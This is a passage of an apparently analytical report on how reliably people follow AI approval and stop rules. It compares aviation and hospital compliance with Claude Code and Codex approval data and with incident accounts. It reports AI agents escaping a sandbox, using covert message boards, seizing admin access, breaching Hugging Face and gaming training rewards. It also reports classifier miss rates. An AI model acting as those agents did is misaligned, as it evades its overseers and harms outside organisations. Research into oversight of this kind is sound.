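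Security operations centres are the teams that watch a company's computer systems for intrusions, and theirs is the existing job closest to judging an AI agent's flags. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. Participants described very high rates of false alarms, which staff have to examine by hand. The 99% in the title reflects participants' impressions rather than a count of logged alarms.

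Many of these alarms were what the researchers call benign triggers. The tool had detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a system administrator copying a large database to a backup server might look exactly like a thief copying it. An analyst can only tell them apart by knowing what the organization's staff normally do, or by asking.

AI agents probably make alerts harder to judge. They are supposed to run unusual commands, retry failed connections and inspect unfamiliar files, so a flag may describe an agent's behaviour accurately and still leave the reviewer unsure whether it matters. Otherwise, reviewing agent alerts is nearly the same job as reviewing security alerts, and OpenAI's security team already judges alerts from Codex. The interviews can't show what share of intrusions analysts catch, because analysts don't know how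 many real ones they dismissed.

### Pilots who should abandon a landing

Airline pilots have a rule much like a stop rule. By a set height, typically 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or 500 feet in clear conditions, the aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps in position. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again.

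Pilots almost never follow the rule to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, their final report to the Flight Safety Foundation, put compliance at about 3%. Earlier industry research had found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those cases. In 100,000 approaches, up to 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would go around in roughly 120 of them.

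These are highly trained people whose own lives are at risk, so the figure is a reason to doubt that engineers will obey a stop rule simply because they understand its purpose.

To find out why pilots continue, the project surveyed 2,340 of them around the world. Each pilot recalled either a recent unstable approach that ended in a landing or a recent go-around. The survey randomly assigned one of the two to pilots who had experienced both, so differences between cautious and bold pilots can't easily explain the results for this group. The table shows some of their average ratings.

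| Pilots' rating | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Fatigue was present (1–6) | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| I agree with the company's policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Company pressure to land influenced us (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers influenced us (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| We made the right decision (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

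Before the decision, pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most, by far, in how risky the situation seemed to them. Those who landed thought they could manage it. Fatigue and company pressure hardly differed between the groups, and pressure from colleagues was slightly higher among those who landed. Of the pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

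Blajev and Curtis also concluded that pilots find the criteria unrealistic. Pilots' own limits do seem looser than many policies. For instance, they thought they could still correct a wrong speed or rate of descent at around 500 feet. But pilots who landed and pilots who went around agreed with company policy to almost the same degree, so disagreement with the rule doesn't explain their different decisions.

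The pilots gave all of these answers after the event. Those who landed safely had good reason to remember the approach as manageable, and those who went around to remember it as dangerous, so the ratings probably exaggerate how differently the two groups saw the risk at the time.

Pilots learn from experience that continuing an unstable approach usually works. Most of those who landed described the landing as normal, and fewer than half said that their company reprimands pilots for continuing. Blajev and Curtis call the result normalization of deviance, meaning that a departure from the rule gradually becomes the accepted way to work.

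Many managers did not know how bad compliance was. The project also surveyed 128 airline managers, most of whom wouldn't estimate a compliance rate. The 34 who guessed the industry's rate put it at 20% on average, and the 54 who guessed their own airline's put it at 34%. About nine in ten of the managers' companies had a programme that analyses flight data, so the information was often available.

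Some of the pilots who landed were probably right to do so. A go-around is an unusual manoeuvre close to the ground, and crews report a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in about one in ten go-arounds. If every crew obeyed the rule, there would be more than 30 times as many go-arounds after unstable approaches. Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing guidance may require go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low, and propose new criteria for airlines to test.

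AI companies have less of an excuse than flight crews. Pausing a training run may be expensive, but it seldom creates a new physical danger. OpenAI's responders also have half an hour to investigate and can consult one another, whereas a crew at 500 feet has well under a minute. These differences make the comparison loose and suggest that operators should do much better than 3%.

Pilots and AI operators face a similar decision, however. Both rules tell people to stop unless they have established that all is well. Aviation has had its rule for years, and crews mostly ignore it. The aircraft keeps descending, and the AI run keeps going, until somebody intervenes, and they have to do so when the goal is close and most past violations have ended harmlessly.

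Compliance can be higher than 3%. A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their compliance rates were close to 100%. Nobody appears to have verified this, and it would be very useful to know how they did it. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic warnings of an unstable approach might be the most effective remedy. They also urged airlines to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

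### How watching changes the numbers

Hospitals have traditionally sent auditors to watch whether staff wash their hands. The auditors see fewer than 1% of the occasions when staff should do so, and the recorded compliance rates are too high because staff soon learn to recognize the auditors.

The Sydney observers spent several weeks on the wards before they began observing, so that nurses would get used to them. If their presence still made nurses more careful, independent checking would be even rarer than 1% on an unobserved day. This effect would be a much bigger worry if the study had reported excellent behaviour.

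Researchers can also hide what they are looking for. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals to record nurses' workarounds. This method shows more natural behaviour, but it raises a question of consent. If an AI company secretly watched its engineers for violations, they might stop reporting problems.

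People still change their behaviour when electronic records replace a human observer. The badges that measured hand hygiene also caused much of it, at least at first. Even while wearing them, caregivers in Dai's research cleaned their hands less than half the time. AI companies already log most of what happens on their systems, so they could measure past behaviour before announcing any new scheme. But to learn whether a second reviewer had formed an independent view, someone would have to look at how the two reviewers communicated, or plant a fault that the first reviewer had supposedly missed.

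### Why there is no single compliance rate

Compliance rates in these workplaces range from about 1% to nearly 100%, and averaging them would be meaningless. Part of the variation arises because researchers count different things. For the same 3,563 doses in Sydney, the compliance rate is 93.5% or 1%, depending on whether a primed check counts. In aviation, most airlines require a go-around when an aircraft exceeds one limit, but a US government data programme counts an approach as unstable only when the aircraft exceeds more than two. A crew that exceeds one or two limits could therefore break its airline's rule without being counted in the government's figures.

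Much of the variation in compliance rates is real. Cleaning your hands takes seconds, while a double-check occupies another person for six minutes and a go-around means abandoning a landing that is almost complete. Compliance also differs enormously between workplaces with the same rule, as it does between airlines if the reports of near-perfect compliance are true. Within a single hospital unit, the rate can change with the hour of the shift, how well staff know the ward and whether anyone is tracking individuals' compliance.

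How often people follow safety rules depends too much on the rule and the conditions for a general answer to be useful, but narrower questions do have useful answers. Staff will probably complete a quick second approval if the software requires it, but the second person will seldom work independently unless the process hides the first person's conclusion. Some people will falsify a record when that is easier than producing a true one. A rule that requires people to stop nearly finished work needs much stronger support than a sentence in a policy, even when those people are experts with a great deal to lose.

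## Approving AI agents' actions: usage records and a controlled test

An agent's software can record every answer to an approval prompt. This makes counting much easier than in hospitals, which had to send observers or hand out badges to learn how often staff followed a rule. Anthropic has published figures from these records for Claude Code, along with an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command.

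Until the summer of 2026, a person answered Claude Code's approval prompts by default, and most of the figures describe that setup. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions. Developers who choose Manual mode still get the same prompts.

### High approval rates and rejected plans

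Anthropic reported in its engineering account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Users may have become less careful between the two reports, but the models may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they do consider some of its approval requests. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before the work begins, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. But a developer who rejects a plan for using the wrong library can still overlook that it deletes the old backups.

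Attentive and inattentive people can both have a 97% approval rate. If five of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and 25 are harmless but unwanted, a careful developer would refuse those 30 and approve 97%. A careless developer who refused 30 at random would have the same approval rate, but would catch only 3% of the dangerous actions on average.

Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve about as large a share of actions as people do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 720 went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted a person in manual mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these, or 99%. In a separate test, it denied about 90% of invented cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. *Governing agent autonomy with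 Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the equivalent classifier at Cursor, which makes another coding agent, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. Human users of Claude Code refuse 3%, which is between the rates for the two automated reviewers.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule, a standing instruction that lets certain commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

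Some allow rules are sensible, such as one for a program that tidies the layout of code. Others permit any shell command, or any Python program, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules permitting any shell command and 43% for rules permitting any Python program, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with an allow rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of the 49.5% of active users with an allow rule, about 24% of all active users had a very broad one (0.48 × 49.5%). Even on this lower estimate, roughly one active user in four had given up most of the protection that prompts offer for commands.

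The habit extends beyond Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python".

These settings are features of the product, so using them is a violation only if an employer forbids it. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that an allow rule lets through, because they produce no prompt. The people most tired of prompts have presumably switched many of them off, so they are underrepresented in the approval records.

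Irritation with approval prompts probably explains many of these rules better than a considered preference for autonomy does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for an agent before it started work. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "allow" for only 10 of the 140 rules. These people were not developers and the stakes were different, but their caution is consistent with the irritation explanation because they hadn't yet spent a week answering prompts.

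### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

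143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, how many only one of them stopped, and how many neither stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
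|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier (second row). If they had reviewed only the commands it allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They should have caught about 16 if human and machine misses were unrelated, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. In real use, though, people in this backup role would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

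Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. Shorter sessions would reduce the approval rate by at most 12 percentage points. The testers who approved the command early on may not have read the prompt, understood it, or cared what happened to a test environment, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

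### Would developers do better on their own code?

Developers working on their own projects would probably have a higher catch rate, because they could lose their own work and they know the project well enough to notice an unrelated command. Neither was true of the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the evaluation concerned approvals.

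The choice of commands probably had the opposite effect, because a "clearly dangerous" command should be easier to spot than most real ones. In one real case Anthropic describes, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. An approval prompt for that action would look like what the user had asked for, unless the user checked which job it named.

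Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven is reliably careful or that every tester is careful about one time in seven. An AI company choosing people to approve high-risk actions could select for carefulness only in the first case. To find out which is true, researchers would have to plant several dangerous commands per tester, spaced far enough apart that testers don't start looking for them.

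Anthropic published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. A vendor recorded the answers, and a count of 143 out of 1,053 leaves little room for interpretation. But Anthropic decided what to compare and what to publish, and it didn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. An independent replication using developers' own projects would be more useful than a larger study by the same company.

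### Higher catch rates in independent experiments

Two independent experiments from 2026 found that people stopped far more bad requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Yan had 34 people approve or deny all 18 actions of an agent that handled errands such as email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

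| | Paid testers | Volunteers, conventional prompt | People supervising errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 20 | 34 |
| Bad requests per person | 1 in a session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 45.0% | 59.6% |
| Acceptable requests refused | Not reported | 8.3% | 5.9% |

The most obvious difference is how often bad requests appeared. People miss more of what they seldom see, and the first study had a single, unexpected dangerous request, while about half of the requests in the second were dangerous. The volunteers and the errand supervisors were also there to judge requests, whereas for the testers each prompt interrupted a coding task. Real approval prompts are much closer to the testers' situation in both respects.

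Sensitivity and criterion, two measures from signal detection theory, allow a more exact comparison. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which real users refuse prompts in general, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with 1.3 for the volunteers and 1.8 for the errand supervisors. Their criterion would be about 1.5, compared with roughly 0.8 and 0.7. On this assumption, the testers were worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and needed much more evidence before refusing. The tasks differed so much that only the direction of these differences is worth taking seriously.

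Both of the higher figures depend on more than the supervisors' attention. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The call went beyond the instructions, but many people would be glad of it, so counting it as a miss makes the supervisors look more careless than they were.

Many of the volunteers lacked the information they needed. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues looked harmless in isolation. For example, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it filled the report with data that the user had said not to share. Another 20 volunteers saw the user's original instruction and a summary of what the action would do. Although they had nothing else to do, they still approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests,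 compared with 55.0% for the volunteers without this information. They also took about twice as long, a median of 33 seconds per decision.

### People don't notice what they miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a related task, reviewing an agent's code. They had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming jobs. In two of the jobs, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result.

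Participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. Asking operators whether they reviewed something properly is therefore a poor way to find out. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the jobs where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of that gap is the time it takes to fix a defect.

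Advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only a handful of people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. The improvement may not last, because people found half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a job with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct job came in between.

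### What developers say about their approvals

Developers admit to a good deal of careless approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. In a smaller survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests:

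- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

The true figures are probably worse, because people are often confident they haven't missed anything when they have. But more than three-quarters of these developers said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. If they do, they should catch an obvious deletion more often than an upload that looks routine.

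Developers who review code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving agents' actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

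One explanation is that developers concentrate on whether the agent does the job correctly. In the same survey, 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. Records of real sessions fit this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, usually by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work, and interrupted the agent in 4.5%.

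This is active supervision, which a 97% approval rate would not show. Experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This is reasonable for ordinary programming, because a developer can correct bad code afterwards, but a correction comes too late if the agent has already published a password.

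### What the automated reviewer misses

The classifier that blocked 89% of the planted commands has done better and worse in other tests. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent working for one of the company's employees went dangerously beyond what the employee had authorized. The table gives the share of dangerous actions the classifier let through in each test. The tests used different versions of the classifier, so the rows don't show a trend.

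| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond what an employee authorized | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands in the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not reported | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant one for everyday use. It is also the least precise because it is based on only 52 cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% from the planted commands.

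The 52 cases can't show whether people would have done better, because Anthropic gathered them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. This means that in some of the cases a person caught the action by definition, and that the set excludes dangerous actions nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Attentive users have an advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant. Anthropic accordingly described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Clearer instructions may also help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission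 checking in coding agents* (2026), an outside study of the permission checkers in three coding agents, reports that they work better when the limits of the user's permission are explicit.

In a further test, a company commissioned by Anthropic attacked Anthropic's models 720 times with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about the classifier because only 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks off.

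### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

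Unlike the experiment with testers, this comparison involves real developers, real projects and real damage. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better. The article is Anthropic's own account of satisfied customers, so it can't show how common the practice is.

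The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and seven automatic ones (2.4% of 300), so auto mode would look safer despite having slightly more sessions with serious harm. Anthropic has not published how many sessions there were or how many were flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

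A company about to change its default could settle the question by first changing it for a randomly chosen half of its accounts. It would then have to count serious harm across all sessions in both halves, including those of users who switched back.

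## Incidents at AI companies: what staff noticed, decided and missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had first seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. Unlike usage records, accounts of incidents cover only a few decisions, but important ones.

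### OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. In August, OpenAI published a technical report whose dates show roughly what staff knew at each point.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board that agents had improvised inside one of the company's services. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. This information apparently never reached the executives responsible for security, and WIRED reported that the reason was unclear.

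On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to one of the hacking evaluations and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the same service. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI later established that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before.

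OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasoning. Agents normally probe networks in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like the benign ones that analysts in security centres see all day. Tracing the activity to an evaluation may also have reassured the responders, though it didn't show whether the agents had stayed within their limits.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Staff restoring it the next day found an administrator account that nobody had authorized, and opened a security incident. This time they acted quickly, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and getting a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening the incident.

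According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Yet one team had seen it in May, and OpenAI's responders had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. The responders fixed the flaws they had found, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

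WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Stuckey added that the investigators' theory that day was very different from what OpenAI knows now.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

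OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents started reading 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If the half-hour stop rule that OpenAI published in August had already applied to this alert, it would have required a pause about two hours before the agents reached the secrets.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It disclosed this publicly the next day, 56 days after the team's observation in May.

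### OpenAI's reply and its critics

OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is not an admission that anyone made the wrong decision with the information they had. OpenAI also said it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the problem.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but an earlier page helps only if the people who receive it are willing to stop the run. The alert on 27 June reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue.

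In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams argued that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the service but didn't add enough monitoring to detect further attempts. Williams called this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did restrict what agents could ask the service to do, but those restrictions mostly dealt with flaws its staff already knew about.

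Other critics blame management more than the responders. In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned executives months before the incident. The employees wrote in emails that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the article's opening, which is reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

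If the newspaper's account is right, weak monitoring was partly a choice by people who had heard the objection. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that calling the agents "rogue" draws investigators' attention away from such choices. They have a point, though large companies receive many security warnings, and newspapers report the ones that came true. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced staff concerns about OpenAI's security practices to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Concerns that persist for that long are hard to dismiss, but they give little indication of what staff should have done on a particular day in June.

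The public record's biggest weakness is that it barely explains why staff decided as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out the observation in May, the on-call decision in June and the response on 5 July. It revealed a great deal about the agents, including that about 1,200 had used the message board, but it couldn't explain why people had let them continue.

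### Anthropic and Irregular: an open connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar problems. Some of its hacking evaluations ran in environments provided by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies but doesn't explain what each had assumed.

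As a result, models broke into the systems of three real organizations, in most cases believing that these were part of the exercise. The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed them until July:

- On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
- By 24 July, it had identified all three incidents. They involved six runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed.
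- On 27 July, it notified Irregular and the three organizations. The two it managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

The evidence had been available for about three months when Anthropic looked for it, and finding it took about a day. The transcripts weren't hard to interpret, but Anthropic had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It later acknowledged that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

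Anthropic listed several measures that might have prevented the incidents. Either company could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Someone could have monitored the runs as they happened, or tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began. Testing the routes would probably have taken the least effort, because an open connection is much easier to find than an unknown software flaw.

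Two competent teams could misunderstand each other this way. Irregular's engineers may think Anthropic wants internet access for a realistic test, while Anthropic's engineers think Irregular has closed the connection. Like the paired students in Skitka's flight simulator, each side can assume the other is checking. Two companies have less chance than the students of noticing the mistake, because they don't share a screen.

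In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, an Irregular spokesperson said the company was still investigating and appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviews look for causes rather than someone to blame. This encourages staff to speak openly, but outsiders can't tell from the resulting review whether someone skipped a required check or no such check was required.

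### Anthropic's training environments: too many flags

Anthropic had a different problem with flags that people did review. Its models learn partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that reward success. A model can learn to cheat if an environment rewards cheating or contains a task that can't be solved honestly. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, the model became inclined to break out of its sandbox in simulated tests.

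Automated systems flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and defects were appearing faster than staff could remove them. Even a small mismatch creates a backlog. If 60 flags arrived each week and reviewers could properly judge 50, for example, 130 would be waiting after 13 weeks. The reviewers could clear them only by getting help, reducing the number of new flags or spending less time on each one.

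In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the review process and asked each environment's owners to test and repair it. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. It reinstated them only after they were fixed.

Anthropic also found that reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It hasn't said how many flags they wrongly dismissed. The 10% figure doesn't show this because it measures the share of environments that had problems.

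Overload is a likely cause of the wrong dismissals, but Anthropic doesn't say so directly. It responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests the old criteria were too loose. Under loose criteria, even reviewers with plenty of time could have made mistakes.

The freeze is also an example of a company stopping valuable work because people couldn't keep up with their checks. Two months earlier, Anthropic had thrown away three days of a training run after staff noticed the model gaming its rewards. Neither decision followed a public scandal. They are some small evidence that people will stop work when they should, unlike the airline pilots who almost never abandon an unstable landing. But Anthropic chose to publicize both decisions, and a company has less reason to announce the times it kept going.

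### Two earlier cases: xAI and Microsoft

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The change broke company policy and bypassed the required code review. xAI promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

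xAI didn't name the person or explain the motive. The change could have been a shortcut by someone who thought it harmless, or a deliberate attempt to misuse the chatbot. In either case, the review step had evidently depended on employees choosing to go through it.

In 2022, Microsoft tested its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

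These cases are relevant because both companies had an approval step that people could bypass, and both products reached users before they were approved. Neither case involved an agent leaving a sandbox.

### Errors, violations, missed communication and overload

The table classifies the main failures. Missed communication means somebody had information a decision-maker needed, but the decision-maker didn't receive it or understood it differently. Overload means people had more checks than they could do properly. The last column gives the main reason to doubt each classification.

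| Failure | Most likely type | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May: security leaders didn't learn of the disallowed internet access | Missed communication | The team may have reported it to someone who took no action |
| OpenAI, 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue | Error | They may have felt pressure not to delay the tests |
| OpenAI, 7 July: evaluations resumed | Missed communication | The leaders already knew that agents had taken administrator control of a service |
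| Anthropic and Irregular: internet access stayed open | Missed communication | Somebody may have skipped a required check |
| Anthropic: reviewers dismissed valid flags | Overload | Loose criteria could have misled reviewers who had enough time |
| xAI, 2025: a prompt change avoided code review | Violation | It may have been sabotage |
| Microsoft, 2022: a test went ahead without board approval | Violation | The team may not have known that it needed approval |

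The reported reply by OpenAI's executives doesn't fit any of these types. If the New York Times is right, they understood the warning and decided that speed mattered more.

None of the failures from 2026 looks like a clear case of staff breaking a rule, although two-thirds of the remote workers in Posey and Shoss's diary study admitted to breaking security rules within two weeks. One possible reason is that companies wrote most of these accounts themselves and were reluctant to report violations by their own employees. Another is that there may have been no rule to break. In August, OpenAI was still developing a framework for which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, so the on-call staff in June may have had no clear stop rule.

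### Did OpenAI's staff get used to the danger?

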